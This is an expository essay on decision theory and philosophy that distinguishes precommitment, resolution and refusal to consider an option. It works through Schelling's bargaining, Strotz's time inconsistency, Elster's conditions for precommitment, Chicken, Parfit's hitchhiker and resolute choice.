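# How to tell a precommitment from a refusal to consider an option

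## The question, and the cases used to examine it

In decision theory and game theory, a precommitment is an act by which an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or state) removes one of its own later options, attaches a penalty to it, or makes it harder to reach, in order to change what it later chooses. An option is an act the agent could perform at a given moment of choice. Economists and philosophers have studied precommitment since the 1950s, both as a way to resist temptation and as a way to win at bargaining. Observers can easily confuse it with other kinds of refusal.

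If two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a road and one announces, "I will not swerve," she could be in any of three positions. She may have made a precommitment by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, so that she can no longer swerve. She may have made a resolution, which is an intention formed in advance and meant to hold against the fear she expects to feel later, and changed nothing in the car or on the road. Or she may be refusing to consider swerving, in which case she leaves it out of her deliberation altogether, without having weighed it and found it worse.

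If the other driver gives way, the car goes straight on in all of these cases, but they differ in what would have happened otherwise. A driver without a wheel goes straight whatever she comes to want. A driver with a resolution could still turn, and might if she reopened the question she had settled (philosophers call this reconsideration). It is hard to say what could move the driver who won't think about swerving. The driver with a resolution is stubborn if she keeps to it despite reasons that, by her own standards when she made it, should reopen the question. For example, she might notice a child in the other car and drive on, even though she would have agreed when she made the resolution that a child there ought to reopen the matter.

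The cases are hard to tell apart. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom say with confidence whether a bargainer's visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or accidental.

### Two starting points in the 1950s

Schelling's essay is one of the two sources of the modern idea. Its central claim is that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided the sacrifice is irreversible and the other side can see it. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If the seller holds out for $19,000, the buyer still gains $1,000 by paying. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the buyer who says he won't go above $16,000. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would lose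 $4,000 by buying at $19,000, so he would walk away, but he would still gain $4,000 by buying at $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale, because the buyer's claim is no longer a bluff.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he said he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw the idea at work all the time, and began writing it up after he moved to Yale in 1953.

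In Schelling's example, the buyer binds himself to influence someone else. The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked why people bind themselves to guard against their own later choices. Strotz bound himself this way by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

Strotz's explanation turns on how people discount the future. He wrote the value of a whole plan of consumption, as a person judges it at date $\tau$, as

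$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption at date $t$, $u$ is the satisfaction it brings at that date, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends only on how far $t$ lies from the present. Because the weights shift as the present moves on, a plan that was best in January may no longer be best in March, even if the person has learned nothing new and the future has turned out exactly as she expected. Strotz proved that people who keep re-evaluating their plans will always confirm them only if the weight has the form $\lambda(t)=k^t$, which means they discount at a constant rate. In that case the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. He saw no reason to expect most people to discount this way.

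Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives a numerical example of the reversal. An agent chooses between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. She multiplies each reward by 0.95 for every week of delay, and by a further 0.95 if it isn't immediate. Today the $100 is worth $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 90.25$ to her, and the $110 is worth $0.95 \times 0.95^2 \times 110 \approx 94.31$, so she chooses the $110. A week later, the $100 is available immediately and worth its full amount, while the $110 is still a week away and worth about 99.28. If she can change her mind, she now takes the $100.

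### Reasoning backwards from the last choice

What should someone do who can see such a reversal coming? Decision theorists work this out on a decision tree, a diagram in which each fork is a moment of choice, each branch an option, and each tip an outcome. The stock example is the one Strotz put at the head of his paper, Ulysses and the Sirens. The Sirens' song is so beautiful that sailors who hear it land on the island and die there. Ulysses wants to hear the song and also to get home. Leave out the famous rope for a moment, and suppose he can either keep well away from the island or sail close by it:

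```
t1 --- distant route ------------------- home, no song
   \-- island route --- t2 --- row on -- home, song heard
                           \-- land ---- death on the island
```

The earlier time t1 is when he sets his course, and the later time t2 is when he hears the singing. Give the outcomes some illustrative values. At t1 he rates getting home with the song at 10, getting home without it at 5, and landing at 0. At t2, with the song in his ears, he rates landing at 10 and rowing on at 5. (One may think of the song as changing what he wants or as robbing him of his wits. The shape of the tree is the same, though a judgement on whether he acts rationally at t2 may well depend on it.)

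A naive chooser plans at t1 as if his current ranking will still hold at t2. He picks the island route because it leads to the outcome worth 10, but when he hears the song he changes his mind and lands. He ends up with an outcome worth 0 by his original ranking. Strotz called someone who does this with money a "spendthrift".

A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the last choice. He predicts that at t2 he will prefer to land, and so will land. The island route therefore leads to death, whatever he intends now, and its value at t1 is 0. The distant route is worth 5, so he takes it. In the general method, which Collins sets out, the chooser finds the act he will prefer in the last period, moves back one period and finds the preferred act there, taking the later act as given, and repeats this until he reaches the present. Sophisticated choosers thus correctly forecast what they will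 later prefer and choose only plans they will then carry out. Strotz called this "consistent planning".

A resolute chooser takes the island route, hears the song, and rows on. He adopts the best plan and carries it out even though, by his ranking at t2, departing from it would be better. He gets the 10 that the naive chooser hoped for. Whether a rational agent can do this has long been disputed. Strotz did not list resolute choice among the ways of coping with inconsistency, and its defenders must explain why anyone should act at t2 on a ranking he no longer has.

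Now put the rope back. In the *Odyssey* the enchantress Circe advises Ulysses to stop his crew's ears with wax and have them lash him to the mast; if he begs for release, they are to tie him tighter. This adds a third branch at t1, and on that branch the fork at t2 has gone, because landing is no longer something he can do. Say the discomfort of the rope costs him 1, so that the branch is worth 9. The sophisticated chooser, who would otherwise have settled for 5, takes the rope. The naive chooser sees no reason to pay for it, since he expects to row past anyway. The resolute chooser doesn't need it, and comes out 1 ahead of the man at the mast. Only the sophisticated chooser has precommitted. (The social theorist Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the model case, later laid down stricter conditions for the term.)

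### Chicken

The game of Chicken, the drivers' contest from the beginning, adds a second agent. It owes much of its fame to Bertrand Russell, who described it in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* as a sport of "youthful degenerates" and compared the nuclear policy of his day to it. Each driver can swerve or go straight. In each cell below, the first number is what driver A gets and the second is what driver B gets.

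| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

Swerving is the safe option, with a loss of 1 at worst. Going straight is the harmful alternative, which may win 1 or cause the crash. A does best to go straight if sure that B will swerve, and to swerve if sure that B will go straight. If A is unsure, the choice depends on the probability $p$ that A assigns to B going straight. Swerving brings A $-p$ on average, and going straight brings $(1-p)-10p = 1-11p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.1$, so B's announcement only has to raise A's estimate above one in ten to make swerving A's better choice.

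But A can reason backwards too. Suppose A goes straight and B sees it while there is still time to turn. B then loses 1 by swerving or 10 by going straight, so B will swerve. A may therefore conclude that B's announcement is empty. Unlike Ulysses, B has the same tastes throughout, and only B's situation changes. Before A chooses, B gains from being a driver who won't swerve, but once A has gone straight, B would much rather be one who does. The credibility of a threat, promise or refusal is the degree to which others have reason to expect that it will be carried out, and B's announcement has very little of it so far.

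Removing the steering wheel is the classic remedy. In a version from Schelling, one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other has to yield if he realises this. A New Statesman piece mentions discarding the wheel and feigning drunkenness together, as ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. But a driver who feigns drunkenness changes only what the opponent believes and can still turn if the bluff fails, whereas a driver without a wheel can't turn.

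### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

In the remaining cases, another party acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in the essay *Precommitments*, a traveller's car has broken down in the desert and he is close to death. A driver offers to take him to the city if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver is a famous expert at reading faces and always knows when someone is lying. (Parfit's original has no expert; he stipulates that lying is impossible.) Once the traveller is safe in the city, paying gains him nothing. If he always does what benefits him most at the time, he won't pay on arrival. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert.

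Unlike Ulysses, the traveller in the desert has no mast and rope to bind him, and he can't sign an enforceable contract or leave a deposit. The driver responds to the traveller's policy, the rule that specifies what he would do in every situation he might face, including standing in the city with his wallet. Is it then rational for him to pay? If so, did he commit himself to paying, and when?

The blackmail case reverses the payoffs. A blackmailer holds letters that could ruin people, and he threatens only those he predicts will pay. His threat is a conditional commitment, which is a commitment to do something only if a stated condition is met. In this case, he will publish the letters if the victim does not pay. Suppose he demands $1,000 and publication would do $10,000 worth of damage. If his predictions are accurate, people who would refuse never hear from him and lose nothing, while people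 who would pay lose $1,000. So it is good to be someone who would refuse. But a victim who has already received the demand must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, and at that point refusing looks like a costly mistake.

Schelling comes close to this case in his remarks on defending oneself against threats. He observed that a person who seems too obstinate to heed a threat may deter it, and that real obstinacy may work better than pretended obstinacy because it is more convincing. But she has to show it before the other side commits itself to the threat. On this account, obstinacy can sometimes have the same effect as a precommitment, even with no rope or bet to enforce it, which makes it still harder to classify a given refusal.

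Someone who hears "I will not swerve", or "I will not pay", and wants to know what sort of refusal it is can ask:

- Did the agent do anything beforehand that changed what it can do now, or what doing it would cost?
- If all it did was decide, can a decision alone bind it?
- Would the refusal give way to the kind of reason that, by the agent's own earlier standards, ought to reopen the question?
- What could an observer or an experimenter look for to tell an agent that binds itself from one that merely resists?
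- Does anyone else have good grounds to rely on the refusal?
- Can a commitment hold an agent who never made it, because it would have been a good one to make?
- And if the option it refuses is the safe one, has it thereby committed itself to the harmful one?

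## Checking what the agent did beforehand

The strictest check on a refusal is whether the agent did something earlier that changed its later options, what it would lose by choosing them, or what it knows about them. If it did, it may have precommitted. If it only made up its mind, it fails this test, however firm it sounds.

Jon Elster gave the test its best-known form in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a book about how people who know that their will is weak can still get by indirect means what a stronger person would get directly. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on whether constitutions can be precommitments, goes through his five conditions closely. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

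1. The agent carries out a decision at t1 in order to make it more likely that it will carry out another decision at t2.
2. If the act at t1 changes the set of options at t2, the new set does not include the whole of the old one.
3. Carrying out the decision at t1 sets up some causal process in the external world.
4. The agent meets less resistance in acting at t1 than it would have met at t2 without that act.
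5. Binding oneself is something one does, and not something one omits to do.

### What the conditions exclude

A precommitment has to be made on purpose, so lucky accidents don't count. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes so that she can't smoke on the train has bound herself, but one who forgets them at home hasn't, even though neither has cigarettes on the train. An observer therefore has to find out why the agent acted as well as what it did.

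Let $A$ be the options the agent would have had at t2 if it had done nothing at t1, and $B$ the options it has after acting. Elster's wording excludes every case in which $B \supseteq A$. Someone who skips a holiday to save money gives something up now, but later she has all her old options and some new ones, so she is only delaying gratification. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, states the stricter condition $B \subsetneq A$, which means that the agent loses some options and gains none. Rothwell's reading is stricter still, requiring that the act the agent wants to avoid be unavailable at t2. On her reading, someone who abuses a prescription medicine hasn't precommitted by leaving it in another room, but comes closer by asking the pharmacist to hand out a little at a time.

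Penalties show how these readings differ. After making his $5,000 bet, Schelling's house buyer can still pay $19,000, so the act he wants to avoid is still available. Rothwell herself points to the passage where Elster gets round this by describing options more finely. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still smoke, but no longer "without any sarcastic comments". In the same way, the buyer can no longer pay $19,000 and keep his $5,000. He could always have paid $19,000 and thrown away another $5,000, so the bet gives him no new option and fits even Verbeek's version. But if options are described this finely, almost any change in the world removes one, so one also has to ask whether losing the option makes a difference to the choice.

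Elster's demand for an outside cause is the requirement that best distinguishes a precommitment from a bare refusal. He meant it to exclude what he called "decisions to decide", in which a person steels herself and does nothing else. He thought these tend to achieve little, though they don't always fail. Someone who has tried and failed five times to give up smoking has good evidence that her will is weak, and it would be irrational for her to rely on it for a sixth attempt. She has to rely instead, for a while, on some structure outside herself.

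Comparing resistance excludes devices that are as hard to adopt as the temptation is to resist. A smoker might join a gym to build the discipline to quit, but if going to the gym takes just as much discipline as quitting, she faces an equally hard problem. The comparison also explains why people bind themselves early, as Ulysses does when he has his crew tie him up before the Sirens start singing.

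The exclusion of omissions is the least secure of the five. Elster conceded that doing and omitting are hard to tell apart and that a person can bind himself by omission. But he did not count this as precommitment proper, because a person's wish to stay in a state is no evidence that he would freely have entered it. He was thinking of moral education. An adult may approve of how her parents raised her, but almost any upbringing could produce adults who approve of it. So a woman whose parents raised her never to think of leaving the family farm has not precommitted, even if she refuses to leave as firmly as someone who has signed a contract. Rothwell's example of a smoker who binds himself by not buying more cigarettes fits this exclusion poorly, because not buying looks like an omission. A smoker who throws away his pack is a clearer example of precommitment.

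The driver in Chicken who only says "I will not swerve" does not meet the outside-cause condition. She may have a purpose, but the car and the road are unchanged, and $B$ is the same as $A$. If swerving has never crossed her mind, she has no purpose either, and there is no act at t1 to examine.

### Removing an option, or putting a price on it

In 1979 Elster sorted precommitment devices by whether they act on the agent's options, character or information. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, gives a plainer list: people remove options, attach penalties to them, delay access to them, or avoid learning that they exist.

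A deadline can remove an option, as the rope and the missing steering wheel do. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) model a task as a graph of states and the steps between them, and they treat a commitment device as a change made to the graph at the outset. One of their examples shows why the timing matters. A writer can finish a report on Thursday night, or on Friday night, when working late is more of a burden. Suppose the burden is 1 on Thursday and 1.5 on Friday, and she doubles any burden she has to bear at once. On Thursday, working that night feels like 2 and working on Friday feels like 1.5, so she puts it off. A Thursday deadline would remove the Friday option and reduce her burden from 1.5 to 1. She will want that deadline on Wednesday, when neither burden is immediate and she compares 1 with 1.5, but she won't set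 it on Thursday, when she prefers to wait.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that deleting options can help a great deal in the worst cases. A sophisticated agent who collects rewards along the way may end up with a share of the best possible total that shrinks exponentially as the graph grows. In a graph with $n$ states (where $n$ is larger than the factor by which the agent overweights the present), for any $k$ above 2, deleting at most a fraction $2/k$ of the steps can guarantee the agent at least $n^{-k}$ of the best total. The guarantee is loose, and in the proof the deletions are made by someone who already knows the best path, which an agent choosing its own deadlines may not know.

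A penalty leaves the act possible and makes it worse. Verbeek turns Ulysses into an office worker who passes a bar, the Sirens, on his way home to Penelope. When he leaves work he would rather go home. When he hears his friends calling from the bar, he will rather join them. Suppose that at that moment the bar is worth 10 to him and home is worth 6, and that earlier in the day he arranged to forfeit some amount $F$ if he goes in. The bar is now worth $10 - F$, so he goes home only if

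$$10 - F < 6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad F > 4$$

| Forfeit | Value of the bar | Value of home | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | goes to the bar |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | goes to the bar and loses 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | could do either |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | goes home |

A forfeit of 3 is worse than none, because he still spends the evening at the bar, which he wanted to avoid when he left work, and he pays the forfeit as well. The forfeit he needs depends on how much the bar is worth to him when his friends call, so if he guesses that value too low, he will set the forfeit too low. If the bar turns out to be worth 12, even the forfeit of 5 won't keep him away. He must also expect to have to pay if he goes. If he thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will collect the 5, it deters him only as much as a certain forfeit of 2.5 would.

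The same arithmetic helps to explain a refusal after the fact. If he has staked 5 and goes home, the stake is enough to explain it, and he needs no strength of will outside the bar. This fits Paglieri's view in *Ulysses’ will* that using outside constraints is a form of self-control but not of willpower. If he has staked only 3 and goes home anyway, something else must have held him, perhaps a resolution. The driver's announcement can also count as a device if her friends would jeer at her for going back on it. But if the other car keeps coming, she loses 10 by going straight and only 1 by swerving, so the jeers would hold her only if they were worse for her than losing 9.

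In 1979, Elster thought that social penalties like these were among the most useful devices, and that removing an option altogether was usually impossible or required too great a sacrifice. He recommended combining them with a change in one's own desires. A person uses the fear of ridicule to push herself through a series of small acts, each of which she couldn't manage by willpower alone, until they become a habit. The penalty may then no longer affect what she does, because she refuses the cigarette out of a lack of desire for it.

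### Adding delay, or handing over the choice

A delay can work even when the option stays open and taking it carries no penalty. In Collins's example of the two rewards, the agent planned to wait for $110 but took $100 a week earlier when it became available immediately. Suppose she had put the $100 in an account that requires a week's notice. When the moment comes, asking for the $100 is worth only 90.25 to her, compared with 99.28 for the $110, so she waits. In this model a much shorter delay would also work, as long as the money no longer counts as immediate, because the extra factor of 0.95 alone cuts the value of the $100 to 95. This helps make sense of Rothwell's verdict on the medicine in the next room. Walking there takes time, but for most people not enough to make the pill feel like something in the future.

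The agent can also give the choice to someone else, as when a drinker hands his car keys to a friend at the start of a party. Rothwell reports an objection by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who took Elster's demand for a causal process literally. Waldron argued that the keys in the friend's pocket are not really a causal mechanism. The friend's promise not to return them, and his willingness to keep that promise, stop the drinker from driving. The device therefore works through another person's judgement, which the drinker doesn't fully control when he hands over the keys. Waldron wasn't objecting that friends are unreliable, since mechanisms can fail too.

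Rothwell replies that the drinker wanted to give up control. This seems right from the drinker's point of view, since at midnight a friend's refusal is as external to him as a locked door, although he can argue only with the friend. Waldron also imagines that the drinker's small child falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or has no licence. He thinks purely causal mechanisms are too rigid because a lock, unlike a friend, can't take such an emergency into account. Rothwell answers that a device can turn out badly and still be a precommitment. That settles what to call the device, but the drinker still has to decide how much discretion to give his friend, who could be persuaded by bad reasons as well as good ones.

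### Hiding an option from oneself

Avoiding the knowledge that an option exists is the borderline case, because not considering the option is itself the precommitment device. Seneca writes that after winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found folders of letters sent to his enemy Pompey by men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral. He burned them to avoid even the possibility of anger. Afterwards he couldn't punish the writers because he didn't know who they were.

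Caesar meets most of Elster's conditions. He had a purpose, he took an action, and the burning changed something outside his own mind. It is less clear that it left him with fewer options. He was still physically able to punish any man in Rome, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is physically able to press the right numbers. But he could no longer pick out the right men on purpose, which counts as losing an option if an option is something an agent can deliberately choose.

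Hiding an option's existence from oneself is harder, since the person who hides it knows what he has hidden. Elster allowed for this in 1979 with a radical strategy in which people make themselves believe something new and also forget that they did so. People more often hide a detail they would need to act. The office worker might ask his friends on Monday not to tell him where they are drinking that week. On Thursday he walks home without thinking of them, and an onlooker may be unable to tell him from a man who has their message on his phone and won't open it.

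The man with the message is looking away at the moment of choice. Nothing he did earlier stops him from looking back, and he could easily do so at any moment. He may never have compared the evening at the bar with the evening at home. If he is avoiding the comparison because he can guess the result, the temptation is already shaping what he thinks about. The man who spoke to his friends on Monday made the comparison when he could still judge it calmly. To learn where they are drinking, he would now have to find someone and persuade them to tell him. If he had merely never asked, his case would not count as precommitment, because Elster excludes omissions.

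Telling each man where his friends are would show the difference between them. The Monday planner was protected only by not knowing, so once he knows, he may well turn round and go to the bar. The man who won't consider the bar could easily have found out at any time, so being told needn't change his mind.

### The power to release oneself

All these devices are only as strong as the cheapest way out of them. Suppose the office worker has staked 5 but can cancel the arrangement with a telephone call that costs him 1 in trouble and embarrassment. He will make the call, and the bar will be worth 9 to him. If $F$ is the forfeit and $e$ the cost of escaping it, what he faces is the smaller of the two, so the device holds only if

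$$\min(F, e) > 4$$

Raising the forfeit to 500 would make no difference as long as the call still costs 1. In the limiting case he bets with himself, so he would pay any winnings to himself. Elster included private bets in his 1979 list for completeness, but ruled them out as precommitments because they set up nothing in the external world.

It therefore matters who can release the agent. Rothwell discusses the philosopher Sam Shpall's contrast between promises and the commitments that follow from a person's own beliefs. She needs permission from whoever she promised to get out of a promise, but only has to revise her beliefs to get out of what they commit her to. A precommitment must, like a promise, require someone else's permission to exit, or at least make the exit slow. A saver who must give a week's notice to close her account can release herself, but not while the temptation is immediate.

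Ulysses gave his crew the power to release him, and Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how they know which Ulysses to trust. The man at the mast is still their captain, but if they follow his latest order, the rope lasts only until he asks them to untie it. If they follow the earlier order whatever happens, he stays tied up even when the ship is sinking. In Homer they keep to the earlier order, with good reason. Ulysses told them in advance that he would beg and what to do when he did, so they learn nothing from his begging that he hadn't already allowed for. A leak in the hull would be different, because he didn't have one in mind when he gave the order. The crew could refuse the requests he predicted and release him for emergencies he didn't, but they would have to tell the two apart, and a man who badly wants to be free will try to make his request sound like an emergency.

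### Elster's second thoughts about constitutions

In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections could be interpreted as the electorate's way of binding itself against its own impulsiveness. In *Ulysses Unbound* he called this a mistake: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." Elections may well have a steadying effect, but he had explained them by that effect without showing that anyone introduced them for that purpose, as his own first condition required.

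Elster also came to doubt that constitutions are self-binding at all, for two reasons. First, they may bind other people, since the framers bind later generations and one group in a society may bind another. Elster argued that in a single person, some part is in charge and can plan against the impulses of the rest, but no group has a comparable claim to speak for a whole society, which has "neither an ego nor an id". Second, constitutions may be unable to bind anybody. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied up, but a society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, except perhaps international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even these can only raise the penalty for breaking them. A constitution also needs some procedure for amendment, or it may prevent sensible changes. Elster saw that framers who loosen a constitution to keep it from becoming a "suicide pact"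 may make it too weak to serve as a "suicide prevention device".

Rothwell objects that Elster had by then forgotten his own account of penalties. If the smoker's sarcastic friends can bind him, then a constitution can bind by making change slow and expensive, even though change remains possible. She has a strong case, especially since the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* still lists higher costs and delays among the ways individuals bind themselves. But it doesn't answer Elster's worry about who binds whom. Rothwell rejects that worry too, because she thinks people can have commitments they never chose. Perhaps they can, but a constraint that others imposed isn't evidence that the agent precommitted, even if it fully explains the refusal.

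Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discussed ambiguities in the concept of precommitment, including the distinction between strategic and nonstrategic precommitment and the traditional claim that people precommit in a cold state to prevent what they would do in a hot one. That claim fits Ulysses better than Schelling's buyer, who is no calmer when he makes his bet than when he haggles over the house.

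Verbeek has a more basic objection, to the idea of preference behind the definition. Elster held that an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if it chooses that thing when offered both. Nobody can then choose against a preference, so an office worker who prefers the bar when his friends call will go in unless he has done something beforehand to prevent it. His decision to go home, made when he left work, makes no difference. Verbeek finds this hard to accept, since it seems sensible for the man to wave to his friends and walk on because he has decided to go home. One could defend the definition by saying, as the philosopher Scott Shapiro does, that a genuine decision itself removes the other option. If it doesn't, the absence of any earlier act shows only that nothing outside the agent constrains it, and the decision may still give it a reason to refuse.

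## Deciding whether a resolution alone can bind

An agent that has only made up its mind fails Elster's test, but it may still be committed if a decision can bind without outside help. The orthodox answer in decision theory is that it can't. The argument needs two premises:

1. At t2, a rational agent takes whichever available option it then prefers.
2. Merely deciding at t1 changes neither what is available at t2 nor what the agent then prefers.

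If both are true, a decision alone doesn't change what a rational agent does at t2, so an agent that expects to want the wrong thing later needs something besides the decision, such as a rope, a forfeit or a friend who will hold the car keys.

Verbeek tells the story of the office worker and the bar in three ways to show how little the decision can then achieve. In the first, the man will still prefer to go home when his friends call, so he has no need to decide beforehand. In the second, he expects to give in against his better judgement, and it is hard to see how a decision he made at the office could make him rational again outside the bar. In the third, he expects to change his mind while still thinking clearly, so by the first premise he will go into the bar. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes the same difficulty, that commitment looks redundant if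 the agent prefers the option it has committed itself to, and irrational if it doesn't.

On the orthodox view, the driver who announces "I will not swerve" has only reported a plan. If she goes straight, she either preferred to do so at that moment or acted irrationally, and in neither case did her resolution give her a good reason to go straight.

### Whether a decision removes the other option

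Shapiro, in *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, disputes the second premise. He thinks the puzzle about following rules depends on a hidden "autonomy assumption", that people who have adopted a rule remain free not to follow it and so make a new choice each time it applies. He suggests instead that someone who adopts a rule constrains her future self to follow it. *Rules and Practical Reasoning*, a thesis on the same puzzle, starts from the dilemma that following a rule is irrational if the balance of reasons is against what it requires, and the rule is irrelevant if the balance is in favour. It proposes that a rule works by preventing the later decision rather than by being one more thing to weigh in it.

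The same thinking lies behind Shapiro's claim that a genuine decision removes the other option. On this view, when the office worker's friends call and he wants to go to the bar, he is only wishing. He takes the one option he has, which is trivially rational. The first premise still holds, since he never passes up something he prefers and could have had.

Verbeek replies that this explains why the man can't enter the bar, when the question was why he shouldn't. If deciding removed the option, it would completely cure weakness of will, and he would walk home even if the singing had left him unable to think sensibly. Nobody could decide to do something and then fail to do it unless something external prevented them. Suppose he decides to go home and then drinks until closing time. Most people would blame him for going back on his decision. Shapiro would have to say that he never really decided,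 so he had no decision to go back on.

If a genuine decision removes the alternative, then a driver who swerves hadn't decided to go straight, and nobody watching can find this out until the cars meet. Some people may find, once they have decided, that they can't bring themselves to do the other thing. But this doesn't follow from their having decided. It is a fact about their psychology that someone would have to establish case by case.

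### Plans that make an option inadmissible

Verbeek gives up the first premise instead, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have too little time and information to work everything out at the moment of action, so they settle some matters in advance and leave the details for later. Someone who plans to attend a conference still has to decide how to get there, but she has already ruled out the faculty meeting at the same hour. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility. The meeting is still available to her, but going would be a mistake while she has the plan. Likewise, the office worker can enter the bar, but his plan makes doing so irrational, and his wife can reasonably blame him if he does.

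Verbeek argues that the plan should reflect what the man prefers at t1, even though he will carry it out at t2, because he distrusts his later judgement. He expects to try to judge well when his friends call, but he will be under pressure, and he thinks his preferences will then reflect the merits of the two evenings less accurately than they do now. Mark, by contrast, is an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. He also foresees a change in what he wants, but he has no reason to think he will judge worse at 16. What is good for him will have changed, so he shouldn't decide now to avoid girls for the rest of his life.

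On this account, a bare decision is therefore worth making when the agent expects something to cloud its judgement. If it expects to be unable to act on its decision, it needs an outside device, and if it expects neither problem, it doesn't need to commit itself. So an observer who hears a bare refusal should ask what the agent thought would go wrong with its judgement. A gambler who has decided to turn down every late-night invitation can reasonably answer that he expected to judge those invitations badly when they came. The driver in Chicken has a weaker answer, because although fear may distort her judgement, she could have foreseen that she would be right to swerve if the other car plainly wasn't going to turn.

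Critics worry that this view lets people create reasons out of nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Buying a non-refundable ticket to a conference changes a person's circumstances and arguably gives her a reason to go, whereas merely deciding to go changes only her mind. Verbeek examines two attempts to explain the force of a decision without conceding that it creates reasons in this way.

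The first comes from John Broome, who separates reasons from requirements. Reasons can be outweighed, while a requirement is strict but concerns only how a person's aims, decisions and acts fit together. Suppose a man wants to dominate the world and can do so only by killing 5,000 people. His aim gives him no reason to kill them. Rationality requires him to take the means or give up the aim, and he ought to give up the aim. Likewise, the office worker must either go home or reconsider his decision. This would make a bare refusal easy to escape, since a person can satisfy the requirement by changing their mind. Verbeek objects that Broome's proposal doesn't explain why decisions normally resist reconsideration.

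The second comes from Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows the orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and the office worker follows his decision because he was better placed to judge at his desk than he is outside the bar. The decision gives him a reason to follow it only if he had that advantage.

Verbeek thinks that people can do more than this. His example is a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, and fairness now requires her to give it to Jane, although nothing favoured Jane before. Broome objected in conversation that this is fair because Peter would have had the treat on heads. Verbeek answers that Peter would have had it only because of what the mother decided. He seems right about her, but she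 began with no preference between the children, and the fairness of the coin is part of the reason she must give the treat to Jane. The example doesn't show that a decision can defeat a clear preference for the other option, as the office worker's would have to. Verbeek is inclined to accept den Hartogh's account of the office worker.

### Doing better by keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed the theory of resolute choice, also rejects the first premise, but on the ground that agents who obey it do worse than they need to. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which nobody is tempted by anything. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of red is one in three, whereas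 the chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three. Suppose that a $100 bet on red is worth $33.33 to a certain woman, and a $100 bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, is worth only $25. (The dollar values are illustrative.) She can choose between two games, both of which involve tossing a fair coin and drawing a ball:

- In the fixed game, she gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.
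- In the open game, she sees the coin first and then chooses a bet. After heads she can have $100 on red, or $2 for certain plus $100 on black. After tails she can have $100 on red, or $2 for certain plus $100 on yellow.

The coin evens out the unknown mixture, so her chance of the $100 in the fixed game is exactly one in three, and the game is worth $34.33 to her. In the open game she could plan to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, which pays a dollar more than the fixed game whatever happens. But once the coin has landed heads, the black bet is worth $27 to her and the red bet $33.33, so she will want red. After tails, she will likewise want red instead of yellow. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, values the open game at $33.33, and picks the fixed game. She ends up a dollar poorer than if she had followed the plan, because she can't count on herself to follow it.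 A resolute chooser picks the open game and bets on black after heads, as planned.

Nothing outside the woman stops her following the better plan, and by her own standards it beats the fixed game however the coin and the ball turn out. McClennen would see a theory of rational choice as defective if it made her give up a sure dollar, and the case for resoluteness here rests on that premise about what rationality is for. His opponents reply that the better plan isn't open to her, since she won't carry it out. They also object that once the coin has landed heads, her reason for betting on black depends partly on a yellow bet after tails that is no longer possible. Jaffray points out that resolute choice therefore requires her to give up separability, the principle that the best choice in one part of a decision tree doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Someone who finds that principle obvious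 will think she should take red.

McClennen describes a resolute person as having reached a cooperative arrangement between her present self and her future selves. Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate, since game theory prescribes sophisticated choice for players who don't. He answers that the successive selves of one person share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He also considers a minimal form of cooperation, in which each self refuses only the acts found solely in dominated plans. (A plan is dominated if some other plan never does worse and sometimes does better.) These refusals prevent anyone from repeatedly charging the agent a fee to return to where it started, but Jaffray shows that the agent may still end up with a dominated plan.

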